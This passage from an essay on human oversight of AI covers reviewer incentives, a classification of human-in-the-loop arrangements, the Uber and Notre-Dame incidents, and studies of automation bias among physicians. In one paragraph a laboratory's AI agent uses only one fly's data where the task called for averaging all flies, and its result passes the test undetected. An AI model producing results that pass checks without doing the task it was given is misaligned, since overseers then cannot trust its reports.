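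Pay makes the problem worse. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A simplified version shows why. Suppose an employer cannot see whether a reviewer has really checked a recommendation, only whether a wrong one got through. It pays $w$ per recommendation unless that happens. A recommendation is wrong with probability $p$, a careful check catches a wrong one with probability $q$, and the check costs the reviewer effort worth $e$. Checking raises the chance of being paid by $pq$, so it is worth the effort only if

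$$w > \frac{e}{p\,q}$$

If 2% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each error, $w$ must be more than 83 times $e$. A reviewer whose check takes one minute would need more than 83 minutes' pay for it. If only 0.2% are wrong, the reviewer would need nearly 14 hours' pay for the same check. A reviewer who approves everything would receive the same pay almost every time.

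Real reviewers also care about their patients, their reputations and the law, so the pay they need is presumably much lower. Still, Bastani and Cachon conclude that organisations may rationally delay better AI, rely on it without review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. An employer could also insert known errors among the recommendations and pay reviewers for finding them, which would show whether reviewers check carefully and give them something to find.

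Reviewers can work more effectively if they know where the AI is weak. Suppose all 20 wrong recommendations are among 100 that the reviewer can recognise as difficult. Checking only those 100 still catches 12 errors, but it blocks just four good recommendations and takes a tenth of the work.

### Where the person sits in the loop

How much a reviewer can achieve also depends on what the system lets the reviewer change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies such arrangements using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A "real query" is a question whose answer can affect the result, so a system that asks 20 questions and ignores the answers makes no real queries.

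| Arrangement | Real queries | A route planner of this kind | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the process | Offers one route to accept or refuse | Tiredness, automation bias, lack of courage to say stop |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Offers several routes to choose from | Unclear output, too little time |
| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | Asks about the trip as it plans, and may end up suggesting the train | Fatigue, unclear roles, biases that build up |

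Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures by where they arise: in the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, or outside circumstances such as laws and workplace pressure. Most accidents involve several of these. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before it. The driver was looking down, having not needed to intervene for 19 minutes. The courts held her liable rather than the company.

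The fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in 2019 is closer to a case of machine advice. The alarm system reported a fire but did not give its exact location. The employee on duty, on his third day in the job, sent a guard to check, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alert. Fire alarms in France do not call the brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so the human check delayed the response to a correct warning.

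Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring cannot satisfy Article 14's requirement for effective oversight. A related case under EU data-protection law supports them. SCHUFA, a German company, calculated credit scores that banks used to decide whether to lend. The EU's highest court ruled that the scores themselves were automated decisions, even though a person was involved in the process, because the banks relied on them heavily.

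They recommend involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. They accept that it also makes responsibility harder to trace, since nobody may know which answer led to the failure. They do not test whether people catch more errors this way, and I doubt that more questions always help. People who consulted medical chatbots could ask as many questions as they liked but still missed many of the right answers.

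### Right answers from wrong methods

A reviewer who sees only the final output can miss a fault in how the system produced it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, gives an example from a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. The task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging the speeds of all the flies, but the agent used only one fly's data. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the test. The researchers found the fault only when they traced the agent's steps.

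Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can observe what it does and have real control over it. In the systems they observed, builders tended to give people ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, without doing enough to help them understand the system or observe what it does. Showing people everything would not solve this, because there can be too much to read. In a study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

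They recommend that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, set limits before the agent starts, and get the level of detail that suits their expertise. They want organisations that deploy agents to arrange access to records and independent review before anything goes wrong, and to give overseers enough time, training and authority. Article 26 covers training and authority but does not mention time.

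These proposals come from fieldwork and interviews, and nobody has measured how many more errors they would catch. They also concern agents that act on their own, but the advice on tracing steps applies too to recommendations, such as the one Amazon's tool drew from an old wiki page.

### Making checks work better

Defenders of oversight can reasonably reply that most of these failures come from bad arrangements, and that better ones exist. The simplest is to force reviewers to pause. The evidence from pathology suggests that hurried people rely more on AI, so extra time should help, but a pause does not ensure that reviewers think. Penda's red alerts forced clinicians to stop and acknowledge them, yet at first this made little difference. Pausing for one minute on each of 1,000 recommendations also takes nearly 17 hours, so pauses make more sense for the dangerous ones.

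Asking people to decide before they see the advice has better support. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, this reduces over-reliance. Explanations reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. But deciding first means the reviewer has to do the whole task. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is. Comparing answers would expose at least 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations in the example, but the reviewer would also disagree with 196 good ones and have to resolve every disagreement.

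An AI can still influence reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing its output. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered again after seeing a language model's diagnosis. When the model's response was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help.

Reversible steps make a missed error less harmful. They also let people learn from the result, as the players of unfamiliar computer games did. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies with results for each trial and found that people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals. Some steps, such as giving an injection, cannot be made reversible.

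Training also seems to help, as coaching probably did at Penda. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent studies suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models if they are also trained in AI.

It is less clear that such training protects doctors when the advice is wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a trial to measure automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the participants had already trained in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Some received recommendations with errors, and others received error-free ones. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians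 six written cases to test whether a nudge would make them more careful, which suggests that its researchers did not expect training alone to be enough.
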